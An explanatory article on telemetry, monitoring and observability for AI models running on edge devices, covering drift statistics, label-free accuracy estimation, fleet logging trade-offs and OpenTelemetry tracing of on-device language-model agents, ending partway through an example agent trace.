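# Telemetry and observability of AI systems deployed on edge devices

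## Edge deployment, telemetry and observability: what the terms mean

Edge deployment means running an AI model on or near the device where its data originate, on hardware that the model's developer does not host. The device may be a phone, a car, a security camera, a factory sensor or a customer's own server. Companies do this to get faster answers, to keep data private, to spend less on servers, or because the device has to work without a connection. But by default, whoever is responsible for the model no longer sees its inputs and outputs. Telemetry makes up for part of this loss by having the device record measurements about itself and send them to someone elsewhere. Usually many similar devices do the same, and all the devices running one system are called a fleet.

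### The path of one request

Suppose someone photographs a mushroom with a phone app that identifies mushrooms. The camera produces an image of perhaps 12 million pixels, or 36 million numbers if each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The phone holds the image in memory briefly, stores it only if the app or the user saves it, and does not send it anywhere.

Then the app preprocesses the image by cropping it, shrinking it to, say, 224 by 224 pixels and rescaling the brightness to the range the model requires. This leaves 150,528 numbers, which stay in memory until the model has processed them. The app normally doesn't save or send them. The model computes one layer of intermediate values after another, reusing the same memory, and ends with a score for each species it can identify, say 500. The app picks the highest score, checks that it clears a threshold and displays that species'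 name, which is the system's action. It may save the name in a history on the phone, but it discards the other 499 scores.

Finally, the user responds. She eats the mushroom, leaves it, or looks it up in a book and finds that the name was wrong. Nearly all of this happens outside the phone. The app can record a tap on a "wrong answer" button, but it sends nothing unless a programmer wrote code to send it.

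If the same model runs on the developer's own servers, the phone sends the photo, and the server preprocesses it, runs the model and returns the name. The developer can store the photo, all 500 scores, the model version and the time of every request, as far as the law and its own promises allow. It can also decide later how to use these records. If someone complains in November about a poisonous look-alike, the developer can search October's requests or run a corrected model on them. When the model runs on the phone, the only data left from October's requests is what someone decided to keep before the app shipped.

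Running a model on a server does not by itself show what happened after a prediction. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops, a financial-technology firm and an industrial firm. Teams in six of the seven sessions kept summary statistics of their model's predictions, and teams in five kept them for the inputs. Teams in only four tracked outcomes, such as how many customers went on to buy. Some outcomes never occur because the system's own action rules them out. For example, a site that recommends one article does not learn how the reader would have responded to another. The sample is small, but it suggests a gap in tracking outcomes, where a server has little advantage over a phone.

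### Who can see what

An edge deployment involves four distinct roles. The developer trained or supplied the model. The operator runs the deployed system and is responsible for it. The device owner physically controls the device and can switch it off, or block or alter its reports. The user is the person whose request the system handles. One party often fills several roles. For example, a phone maker may be both developer and operator of a dictation feature. The device owner and the user can also be different parties, as when an employer owns the phone that an employee uses.

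The table shows what each can see by default, before anyone adds telemetry. This follows from where the computation takes place. The third row is a hybrid deployment, which handles some requests on the device and sends others to a server.

| Case | Developer | Operator | Device owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller sensor that listens for faults in a factory machine | Nothing | Only what the product transmits as part of its job, such as an alarm | The alarm, and the state of the machine | The alarm, and what an inspection then turns up |
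| Phone feature, such as the mushroom app | Nothing | How many people installed the app, but not what it tells them | The screen, and the phone's own figures for battery and data use | The photo, the answer and what came of it |
| Hybrid assistant | Requests that reach the server, if the developer hosts it; otherwise nothing | Requests that reach the server; nothing of those that stay on the device | The screen, and that some data left the device | Own requests and answers, often without knowing which machine produced them |
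| Downloaded weights (the model's learned numbers) on a private machine | Nothing after the download | Everything it chooses to record | Everything, if owner and operator are the same party, as they often are | Own requests and answers |

The user's column has the most information about whether the answer was any good, which matters most. But each user sees only one case, and nobody sees the whole fleet. Pooling what users know requires collecting it from them, which reduces their privacy. Differential privacy, a guarantee that published results barely depend on any one person's data, limits that loss but doesn't eliminate it.

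Nordic Semiconductor's *Model lifecycle and observability* describes one way to get more than "nothing" from the sensor in the first row. While building the model into the application, engineers choose which statistics to collect. The company's software library then updates those statistics each time the model runs and periodically uploads a snapshot. Answering a question that nobody anticipated before the sensor shipped may therefore require a firmware update.

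### Telemetry, monitoring and three kinds of record

Telemetry is both the data and the sending of it. Monitoring means checking that data against expectations after it arrives, to notice problems and act on them. An operator can collect plenty of telemetry without monitoring it.

Engineers usually sort telemetry into metrics, logs and traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software makers a common way to produce and move such data, defines a metric as a measurement captured while the program runs, a log as a recording of an event, and a trace as the path of a request through an application. Its *Observability primer* names these three as the signals that application code must emit before anyone can ask questions about it. OpenTelemetry became a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in May 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes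 Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026).

For the mushroom app, a metric might be the number of photos it classified today or the average time per photo. A log entry might record that at 14:03 the phone ran short of memory and the app stopped. A trace would link the steps for one photo and show how many milliseconds it spent in the camera, preprocessing and the model. In a hybrid system the trace has to continue from the phone to the server, so both must attach the same identifier to the request. If the phone's data never arrives, the operator sees only the server's part of the trace.

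None of the three has to record whether the app identified the mushroom correctly. A common format specifies how to transmit records but doesn't ensure that they contain the information people need.

### Observability and a test for reports

The primer describes observability as understanding a system from the outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings, which is a fair description of what engineers want. The word also has an older, stricter meaning, under which a system can be proved unobservable.

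That meaning comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) studied machines whose condition at any moment can be described by *n* numbers. He called these numbers the state, the smallest set one must know now to predict what the machine will do next. Instruments do not read the state directly. They measure outputs, which Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) describes as many-to-one functions of the state, so different states can give the same reading.

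In the simplest case, the state is a list of *n* numbers that changes by a fixed linear rule at each time step, x(k+1) = Φx(k), and a single instrument reads a weighted sum of those numbers, y(k) = b·x(k). A quantity is observable if someone can work out its exact value from readings over a finite stretch of time. Each reading gives one equation about the starting state: y(0) = b·x(0), then y(1) = b·Φx(0), and so on. Kalman proved that the whole state is observable exactly when *n* successive readings give *n* independent equations. If they give fewer, further readings add no new independent equations.

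A gauge shows only the total water in two tanks, each of which loses half its water every hour. If the tanks start with 3 and 1 litres, the hourly readings are 4, 2, 1. If they start with 2 and 2, the readings are the same, so no number of readings can distinguish the two cases. If the second tank instead loses three quarters of its water each hour, the same gauge reads 4 and then 1.75 when the tanks start with 3 and 1, but 4 and then 1.5 when they start with 2 and 2, so two readings are enough to tell the cases apart.

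Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, carried the idea beyond linear rules. They call two states indistinguishable if, for every input one could apply, both produce the same output. A system is observable if no two different states are indistinguishable. From here it is a short step to a test that works for any report from any device:

*A report answers a question only if no two situations with different answers would produce the same report.*

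Let r(s) be the report that situation s produces, and let q(s) be the true answer in that situation. Then r(s) = r(s′) must imply q(s) = q(s′).

The test requires less than full observability because it concerns one question rather than the whole state. The gauge on the identical tanks passes for the total amount but fails for the amount in the left tank. The result also depends on which situations are considered possible. If we assume the two tanks started out equal, the total determines how much is in each. So when someone claims that telemetry establishes a fact, it helps to ask which situations the claim excludes and why. Such claims often leave out the possibility that the device sends false reports. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software a machine is running, partly addresses that problem.

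Operators also have less choice of inputs than control theory assumes, since they usually get only what users supply. Hermann and Krener allow the observer every admissible input, and they point out that even an observable system may have some inputs under which two states can't be told apart. If the mushroom app fails on one rare species, and nobody has photographed that species yet, a faulty fleet sends the same reports as a sound one.

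The test is also strict, since a report that fails it may still be good evidence. For example, a jump in "wrong answer" taps makes it more likely that there is a fault, even though many mistaken users could produce the same jump.

The mushroom app sends a message only when it crashes. The operator can therefore answer "did the app crash?" only if every message gets through, because a phone that crashed and then lost its connection looks just like one that never crashed. A daily "still running" message would help, because when it arrives the operator knows that the phone is working. When it doesn't arrive, the phone may be broken, switched off or out of range, or its owner may have blocked the report.

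A crash report can't show whether the app names mushrooms correctly. Suppose one phone gets every mushroom right and another labels every death cap edible, but both run equally fast and never crash. Neither phone sends a crash report, and the daily message doesn't distinguish them either. Such systems usually go wrong this way. Leest and colleagues describe them as failing silently, through wrong decisions rather than crashes.

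More detailed reports help only if they cover the part of the path where the fault lies. Nordic Semiconductor gives the example of an application that applies its decision threshold to the wrong class. The library computes its statistics from the model's scores before the application acts on them, so the statistics stay within bounds while the product visibly misbehaves.

### What practitioners want to know, and how far logging gets them

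The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected many questions to which the test can be applied. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on three virtual workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops were for federal staff, invited outside experts and a larger consortium, with listed attendances of 33, 26 and 157 respectively. These add up to 216, although the text also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The report is a careful record of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how well any monitoring method works, and it focuses mainly on frontier generative AI rather than small models on devices.

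It sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers transparency and quality for the people who use the system. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring checks whether the system promotes human flourishing.

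The first two matter most for edge devices, and the test gives very different results for them. A phone can time its own model and count its own crashes, so operational questions often have answers on the device. Functionality questions usually need ground truth, the correct answer for each input, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of it among the barriers. The same goes for detecting drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to correct answers. Security at the edge matters for both the model and the reports, because an attacker or a device owner may tamper with either. Compliance matters wherever a law requires or restricts records. Human factors are visible only through users' taps and corrections, and large-scale impacts are hardly visible at all.

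The NIST report names one operational barrier to logging, which is that logs are fragmented across distributed infrastructure. When parts of a system run in separate places, their logs are hard to capture and combine. The report also cites work on multi-agent systems, where communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. The evidence for these points is a handful of quotations in one of the categories that workshops and papers discussed least, and nobody quantified how much goes missing. The difficulty is likely to be greater when the system runs on a million phones, each with a different owner. Downloaded weights are even harder to monitor, and one participant said, "Open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

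### What the edge adds

A server in a data centre has mains power and a fast network connection, so logging rarely takes resources that its main work needs. On a battery-powered sensor, every radio transmission drains the battery, and every stored record takes up memory that the model could use.

Edge devices tend to send summaries to save bandwidth. Suppose a sensor sorts sounds into ten classes once a second, producing 86,400 results a day. At four bytes per number, sending ten scores and a timestamp for each result takes 3.8 megabytes per sensor, or 380 gigabytes a day for a fleet of 100,000. Sending only a daily count for each class takes 40 bytes per sensor.

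However, different situations can produce the same summary. Over a day, a sensor that alternates between "normal" and "fault" every second and one that switches once, at noon, both report 43,200 of each. These counts show how often the model output "fault", but not whether its output was stable. Nordic Semiconductor's library can also report how often predictions switch and how long unbroken streaks last, which distinguishes the two sensors with little overhead. But someone has to decide to check for stability before choosing the summary.

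Edge devices connect intermittently, so a device that has been offline for a week reports late, or overwrites its oldest records when its memory fills up. The devices that drop out are also not a random sample. A mushroom app, for example, gets most of its use in woods with poor reception.

Hardware varies too. One model may run on dozens of different chips and at different levels of quantisation, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision so that it fits on small hardware. The same photo can therefore get different confidence scores on different phones. If the fleet's average confidence falls, the model may be receiving harder photos, or more people with cheap phones may have installed the app, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which. Adding the phone type to each report would help distinguish these causes but also make each phone a little easier to identify.

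## Observing a classifier's inputs and outputs without knowing the right answers

Many models on small devices are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as two seconds of motion data from a wristband, and returns a probability for each class it can recognise. The wristband can summarise these probabilities with little computation, but neither it nor the operator has a record of what the wearer was actually doing. How much the operator can infer about accuracy from the summaries depends on what they are willing to assume.

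### What a small device can count

Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF Edge AI Observability Library* documents a complete design of this kind for microcontrollers. In a wristband that sorts movement into idle, walk, run and jump, for example, the application passes the four probabilities to the library after each inference (one run of the model on one input), and the library updates a set of counters. The device later uploads snapshots that contain the counters but not the individual probabilities.

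Sixteen of the counters form a transition matrix. For every two consecutive inferences, the library adds one to the cell whose row is the most probable class in the first and whose column is the most probable class in the second. In an invented example from the documentation, "walk" followed "walk" 210 times, "walk" followed "idle" 38 times and "idle" followed "walk" 36 times. Across the whole table, the most probable class changed in 118 of 501 pairs, or about 24%. That is far too many changes for someone on a steady walk, but it may be right for someone doing housework.

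For each class, the library also keeps a histogram of the probabilities that the model gave that class. With ten bins, a probability of 0.47 for "walk" adds one to the fifth bin of the "walk" histogram. If two wristbands each report "walk" 400 times, one with probabilities near 0.95 and the other near 0.45, their histograms will differ.

Another row for each class counts streaks, which are runs of inferences with the same predicted class. Engineers can set a tolerance for brief changes in the prediction. With a tolerance of zero, the sequence walk, walk, run, walk, walk makes streaks of two, one and two. With a tolerance of one, the library skips the lone "run", and the sequence makes a single streak of four. The library records a streak only when it ends, so a wristband stuck on "idle" all day has empty streak rows. Engineers can spot the fault in its transition matrix, where every count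 is in one cell.

The last output metric describes how certain the model is. It includes the normalised entropy, H(p)/ln N, where N is the number of classes and H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The normalised entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has an equal share. For p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02), the four terms of H(p) are about 0.095, 0.150, 0.105 and 0.078, which add up to 0.428. Dividing by ln 4, or 1.386, gives 0.31. The metric also includes the top-two margin, which is the highest probability minus the second highest, here 0.85.

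One answer can be more uncertain than another by entropy but less uncertain by margin. For (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), the entropy is 0.85 and the margin is 0.40. For (0.52, 0.48, 0, 0), the entropy is lower, at 0.50, because two classes have zero probability, but the margin is 0.04, so a tiny change in the input could change the answer. The library keeps a histogram of each measure. It also counts how often the top class changed, and how often the new top class had a probability above 0.5. Frequent changes of the second kind suggest that the model is confusing two classes despite its apparent confidence.

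With four classes and ten bins, the transition matrix needs 16 counters, the probability and streak rows need 80, and the certainty metric needs 30. The 126 counters take four bytes each, or 504 bytes in total before the library encodes them for sending. This total stays the same however many inferences the wristband makes, but the transition matrix grows with the square of the number of classes. For the mushroom app's 500 species, it would have 250,000 cells and take up a megabyte, so the developer would probably leave it out.

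The library can also summarise inputs, using built-in metrics suited to devices that listen for a spoken command. Such a device usually turns sound into mel features, which measure the energy in pitch bands spaced roughly as in human hearing. One metric keeps histograms of four energy statistics, including the average and the peak. Another keeps eight histograms that describe the shape of the sound, such as the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands. With ten bins per histogram, the two metrics add 120 counters, or 480 bytes. The energy histograms work only if engineers first measure the normal range on representative recordings. The default range is a placeholder, and if the upper limit is far too low, the average and peak readings fall into the top bin.

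By default, the device prepares one snapshot a day and sends it over Bluetooth or the internet. The library then resets its counters. If the previous snapshot has not been sent yet, the counters keep running, so the library loses no inferences but the next snapshot covers a longer period. The operator therefore has to divide the counts by the number of inferences before comparing devices. Each snapshot also keeps little information about the order of events within it.

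Nordic Semiconductor suggests looking at when and where a change appears. A shift that builds up over weeks or months is typical of drift, while a sudden one right after an update points to a bug in the code that prepares the inputs. For example, if an update changes an accelerometer's range from 2g to 16g and the application doesn't allow for it, the application reads every movement as eight times too small. Each number still looks valid, and the metrics look much as they would if people had started moving more gently. A sustained fall in sound energy across many devices suggests failing microphones, while a change in the balance between pitch bands suggests noisier surroundings. These are sensible rules of thumb, but the documentation reports no field trial of how often they give the right diagnosis. Nordic's own analysis tool can't read the snapshots yet, so each operator has to build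 the comparison.

### Kinds of drift and the population stability index

The comparison needs a baseline, such as the same counts from a trial before launch. A difference from the baseline may be drift, and how drift affects accuracy depends on the kind of drift. Here, X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answers.

Covariate drift changes how often each kind of input occurs, P(X), but leaves the chance of each answer for a given input, P(Y|X), unchanged. If the mushroom app's users start taking photos at dusk, the app gets darker photos, but the correct name for any given photo stays the same. Label drift changes how common each correct answer is, P(Y), while each class still produces the same sorts of input, so P(X|Y) stays fixed. This happens when one species becomes much more common in autumn but looks the same as it did last year. In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the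 same input now has a different correct answer. If mycologists split one species into two, some of the app's previously correct names become wrong, although the photos haven't changed.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, which *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) calls "prediction drift". The difference matters here because "label" can also mean the correct answer, and a device can count its own predictions but not the correct answers.

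The population stability index is a common measure of how far a set of shares has moved. It is Σ(q − p) ln(q/p), where p is a class's baseline share and q is its current share. If the four movement classes each had 25% of the predictions before launch and now have 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the index is about 0.23.

| Predicted class | Baseline share p | Current share q | (q − p) ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
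| Idle | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Walk | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| Run | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| Jump | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.071 |

The terms add up to about 0.23. No term can be negative, because q − p and ln(q/p) always have the same sign, so a rise in one class can't cancel a fall in another. The index works equally well on the bins of a histogram, such as the entropy or energy histograms above. If a class has no predictions in one period, its logarithm is undefined, so the software has to add a small constant.

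This change would trigger an alarm set at 0.2 but not one set at 0.25, and neither threshold follows from the formula. A single device also produces noisy shares. Chance alone gives an index of roughly the number of classes minus one, divided by the number of inferences, so a wristband that has made only 30 inferences scores about 0.1 on average even if nothing has changed. Pooling counts across the fleet removes most of this noise, and the counts can be added up without exposing any one person's. But with millions of inferences, significance tests detect changes too small to matter, and Leest and colleagues report that engineers end up with more alerts than they can usefully follow. The baseline should also come from similar hardware, since different devices can give different scores for the same input.

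### Why a drift alarm is not an accuracy alarm

An index of 0.23 shows only that the wristbands now report less idling and more jumping. The model may still be right every time, because the wearers may have taken up skipping rope. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website that uses a model to predict which customers will leave, where a sudden drop in logged visits by younger users sets off a drift alert. The statistics behind the alert don't show what caused the drop. It may be a marketing campaign for older shoppers, which is harmless. A competitor's sale might have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the format of the data, in which case the data pipeline needs repair.

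Failures can also occur without any drift. Suppose two fleets of wristbands each make 1,000 inferences while their wearers idle for 200, walk for 400, run for 300 and jump for 100. The first fleet labels everything correctly. The second labels 100 of the walks "run" and 100 of the runs "walk". Both fleets report 400 walks and 300 runs, so the stability index between them is zero, even though the second fleet's accuracy is 80%.

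The richer counters might distinguish the two fleets, for instance if the wrong answers came with lower probabilities or in short bursts. But people in the second fleet who walk briskly with swinging arms could produce the same motion data as runners in the first, and people who jog while holding a cup of coffee could produce the same data as walkers. The model would then return the same probabilities for both fleets, and every histogram would match. By the test for reports, no summary of inputs and outputs can measure accuracy in this case, because any summary would be identical for both fleets.

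This case is contrived, and an operator could reasonably object that a model usually gives lower probabilities when it is wrong. A family of methods for estimating accuracy without labels relies on that tendency.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The obvious way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence across the fleet, so an average of 0.85 gives an estimate of 85% accuracy. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Models that are calibrated on familiar data are generally not calibrated on unfamiliar data.

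*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence instead. Before launch, the developer runs the model on labelled data held out from training. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 examples right. The developer then finds the confidence threshold that leaves exactly 100 examples below it, say 0.62. Confidence can be measured as the highest probability or as negative entropy. Those 100 examples needn't be the model's 100 mistakes, because only the totals have to match. In the field, the device counts how many answers fall below 0.62. If 1,800 of 10,000 do, the estimated error is 18% and the estimated accuracy 82%.

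With s for the score and f for the model, the developer chooses a threshold t so that the share of validation examples with s(f(x)) < t equals the model's error rate on them. The estimated error rate in the field is then the share of field inputs with s(f(x)) < t. Besides the number of inferences, a device only has to count how many inputs score below t.

The old threshold is not guaranteed to stay correct on new data. Garg and colleagues point out that some other threshold would match the error there, but their main empirical finding is that the old one works remarkably well. They tested it on several image and language benchmarks, with artificially corrupted images, newly collected versions of old datasets, and subpopulations that were absent from training. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. That is a strong result, but it only shows accuracy relative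 to those methods, and the researchers could check their estimates against the benchmarks' labels, which an operator in the field doesn't have.

The same paper proves that no such method can work in general. Even if the developer knows the full distribution of inputs and answers in the validation data and the full distribution of inputs in the field, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the developer's assumptions leave just one possible P(Y|X) for the field. A single P(Y|X) is enough because, together with the input distribution, it determines how often any classifier is right. If two versions of P(Y|X) fit everything the developer knows, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and no calculation from the same data can be right for both. Anyone who knows P(Y|X) could also write down the best possible classifier, so finding the accuracy is in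 general as hard as solving the original problem.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with overlapping bell curves. A factory sensor that registers only "loud" or "quiet" shows the same thing. In validation, half the machines are faulty. Faulty machines are loud 90% of the time and healthy ones 30%, and the model reports a fault whenever a machine is loud. Out of 1,000 readings, it correctly identifies 450 faulty machines and 350 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 80%. In the field, 84% of readings are loud.

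Suppose first that this is label drift. Faulty and healthy machines sound as they always did, but the proportion b of faulty ones has changed. Then 0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.84, which gives b = 0.9. Out of 1,000 readings, 810 come from loud faulty machines and 70 from quiet healthy ones. The model classifies these 880 correctly, so its accuracy has risen to 88%.

Now suppose the change is covariate drift. Loud readings have become more common, but a loud reading still means a fault 75% of the time, as it did in validation, and a quiet one still means a healthy machine 87.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 readings, the model gets 630 of the 840 loud ones and 140 of the 160 quiet ones right, so its accuracy has fallen to 77%. The sensor sends the same report in both cases. If the operator drops both assumptions, because someone may have moved the machines into a noisier hall, the report is compatible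 with any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

The estimate is therefore only as good as the assumption about what changed, and that assumption has to come from outside the model. Most of what the 2025 and 2026 reviews add concerns this outside information. Leest and colleagues studied 94 papers that use context, which they define as any information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and correct answers. For the website above, the context would be the marketing calendar, the data pipeline's error logs and news of competitors. Such information helps by ruling out some of the situations that would produce the same alert.

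*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources. Fifteen of them identify missing ground truth as a problem, and eight propose a way to address it, typically an indirect signal. The review lists two open problems: the reliability of those signals and the effect of the operator's interventions. For example, retraining changes the model and its confidence scores, so a threshold set before retraining may no longer apply. The review recommends checking an indirect signal against real answers on a sample of cases, including cases that raised no alarm, to find out what the signal misses.

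### Nazar: detecting drift on phones and tracing its causes

Some context is available on the device itself. The Nazar system (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) collects it automatically and uses it to explain drift across a fleet of phones.

The researchers first compared eight published ways of detecting drift and ruled out most of them as unsuitable for phones. Some need a collection of drifted examples in advance. Others run a second model, which may be too much for a weak phone, or use backpropagation, which some compressed models don't allow. Of the two remaining methods, the simpler flags an input if the model's highest probability is below a threshold, 0.9 by default, so an output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) is not flagged. The other, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares a batch of these probabilities with those from the training data. On an even mix of clean and drifted images,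 the batch test did slightly better than the threshold with batches of more than four and worse with smaller ones. The researchers chose the threshold because batching raises awkward questions, such as how long to wait for a phone that takes few photos.

After every inference, the phone sends a server a log entry containing the result of the check, the device's identity, its location, the local time and the model version. It also uploads a sample of the inputs, 1% by default. At that rate, 100,000 phones each taking ten photos a day would upload 10,000 photos a day.

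A single flag is unreliable evidence, so the server searches for combinations of attributes that often occur with flags. Many of the resulting candidates overlap. For example, if photos taken in Hamburg at night are often flagged, the search may return "Hamburg", "night" and "Hamburg at night". Two procedures, set reduction and counterfactual analysis, then remove most of the overlap and rank the remaining candidates. Nazar adapts the model separately to each likely cause, using the sampled inputs without labels, and sends the adapted versions to the phones. For each new input, the phone uses the version whose attributes match best. The process is automatic by default, but an operator can choose to receive alerts and decide on each adaptation.

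Hao and colleagues tested Nazar on two streams of images. One came from cars driving through European cities, and the other imitated an app that identifies species. On the driving images, Nazar's accuracy was on average 15% and at most 22% higher than the methods they compared it with. On the drifted images alone, the gain averaged 19% and reached 50%. The researchers could measure these gains because they had the labels. An operator with a real fleet would see only that flags became rarer after an adaptation, which would also happen if the model had become more confident without becoming more accurate. Inputs that the model gets wrong with a confidence above 0.9 also never raise a flag.

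Nazar's server can sort individual log entries by place, time or model version, so the operator can ask new questions later, which is harder with the wristband's 504 bytes a day. But the entries also record where each phone was whenever its owner used the app, and Nazar is designed to run without the owners noticing.

### Substitutes for ground truth

If confidence and context can't settle the matter, the operator needs at least some correct answers.

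User corrections are the easiest evidence of errors to collect. Suppose users of a mushroom identification app tap "wrong answer" 300 times in 10,000 photos. If they report half of all errors, there were 600 errors and the app is 94% accurate. If they report a fifth, there were 1,500 and it is 85% accurate. The taps alone don't show which estimate is right, and people who know mushrooms well enough to spot an error probably rely on the app least. Corrections are more useful for finding particular mistakes or noticing a sudden rise in errors after an update.

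Sometimes the correct answer becomes available later, for example when a technician opens a machine and checks whether a bearing is worn. To evaluate the prediction, someone has to link it to this finding, so the device must have kept a record of the prediction. Inspections are also selective. Technicians inspect machines that triggered an alarm, so they discover a missed fault only when the machine breaks down. Naveed and colleagues note that corrective action can prevent anyone from learning the answer, as when the factory replaces a suspect part straight away.

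A larger model on a server can stand in for an expert. The device sends it a sample of inputs, and the operator counts how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on 12% of inputs and the larger model is wrong on 5%, the small model is wrong on between 7% and 17%. The lower figure applies if the small model was right every time the larger one was wrong, and the upper figure if they made the same mistakes together. Models trained on similar data often share mistakes, so the true figure may well be nearer the top of the range. The 5% also has to hold for inputs from the field, but measuring either model's error rate there requires the right answers. The inputs also have to leave the device, which removes one of the main reasons for running the model there.

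The most reliable substitute is to have experts label a small random sample. With 400 photos and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. This holds for any kind of drift because the estimate doesn't use the model's confidence. However, the sample must be random, and in practice it includes only photos from people who agreed to share them and whose phones had a connection. A small sample also gives little information about rare cases. If one photo in 1,000 shows a death cap, a sample of 400 has a two in three chance of containing none, and the app could then mislabel every death cap without affecting the estimate.

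Naveed and colleagues suggest sampling more of the cases where the model was uncertain, monitors disagreed or an error would have serious consequences. This finds more errors for the same effort, but the sample overstates the error rate unless the operator corrects for how likely each case was to be selected.

### What practitioners monitor

The reviews suggest that practitioners mostly monitor what they can measure without labels. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues examined, the most common topics are operational performance (such as speed, errors and cost), changes in the inputs, safety, and changes in the predictions. Predictive performance also gets substantial attention. Concept drift, the kind of drift that most directly makes a model wrong, appears in only two of the 94 sources. The ranking is based on counts of publications, not companies, and partly reflects what vendors offer,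 because 39 of the sources are websites of monitoring tools.

Processor and memory use can stay normal while a model gets worse, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. Drift alarms often rest on individual judgement. Leest and colleagues describe engineers who write rules such as "alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%" and record the reasons only in chat messages or private notes. When those engineers leave, their successors don't know what the alarms were for.

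There is little evidence that any of this works in the field. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The most common complaint, found in 31 sources, is that it is hard to tell which part of a system caused a problem. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do most of the investigating. They can investigate when a model runs on a company's own servers, because the inputs and logs are available there. Only one of the review's 94 sources deals with edge deployment, and it concerns monitors for models inside safety-critical systems, so the review offers almost no evidence about how people investigate problems when the inputs never left the device.

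## Observing language models and agents that run on a device

A language model writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Counting its predictions the way a wristband counts "walk" and "run" would take too much memory. With perhaps 100,000 tokens as classes, the transition matrix alone would have 10 billion cells and take up 40 gigabytes. A device could record the average entropy per token instead, but that mostly measures uncertainty about wording. Entropy is high when the model splits its probability between "on Friday" and "this Friday", even though the day is the same, and it can be almost zero when the model states a wrong date it has learned.

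The whole answer matters, and nobody can list the possible answers in advance. With that vocabulary, ten tokens can form 10⁵⁰ different sequences, so almost every answer is new, and a separate counter for each would read zero or one. Someone has to read a few answers along with their questions to judge whether they are good. These include people's messages, medical worries and unfinished work. The mushroom app could report a species and leave out the photo, but a language model's output is often as private as its input.

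Agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop, are harder to observe. The model picks an action, such as reading a file or running a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks again. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed four coding agents, which write and edit software, in one small deployment for 93 days. The 51 sessions lasted from 1 to 526 turns and averaged 107. The researchers point out that a request with 10,000 input tokens could be a successful change to the code, one of a string of failed retries, or an attempt that a policy blocked. The token count therefore can't show whether the work succeeded.

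### The trace of one task

The trace of an agent's task records each step as a span with a start and an end time, and the difference between them is the step's latency. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* standardises what the spans contain. The span for a model call can include the model requested, the model that generated the response, the number of input and output tokens, the reason generation stopped and the type of any error. The span for a tool call includes the tool's name.

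The conventions allow for a model that runs in the same process as the application, as it might on a phone. However, the predefined provider names are all companies or cloud services, so the developer of an on-device model has to invent a name.

OpenTelemetry treats prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results as optional data. It advises toolmakers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. An operator who needs them can add them to the spans. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. On a laptop, the separate store could be a folder that stays on the machine.

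These defaults come from a version that OpenTelemetry labels "Development". Its companion document on agents, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, has the same label. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article on a software vendor's site, reports that they were still in development on 21 August, with no official release. Field names and defaults may therefore still change.

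Suppose a student asks an agent on her laptop to delete the old drafts in her thesis folder. The agent uses a small local model and has two tools, one for listing files and one for deleting them. The trace might look like this:

| Step | Recorded by default | Added when content capture is on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | local-4b; 812 tokens in, 31 out; 2.1 s; stopped to use a tool | The student's request to delete the old drafts in her thesis folder, and the model's choice to list the files |
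| 2. Tool call | list_files; 0.01 s; no error | Folder: thesis. Result: thesis.docx, chapter4_old.docx |
| 3. Model call | local-4b; 890 tokens in, 64 out; 3.4 s; stopped to use a tool | "chapter4_old.docx is an earlier draft, so I will remove it", and the choice to delete that file |
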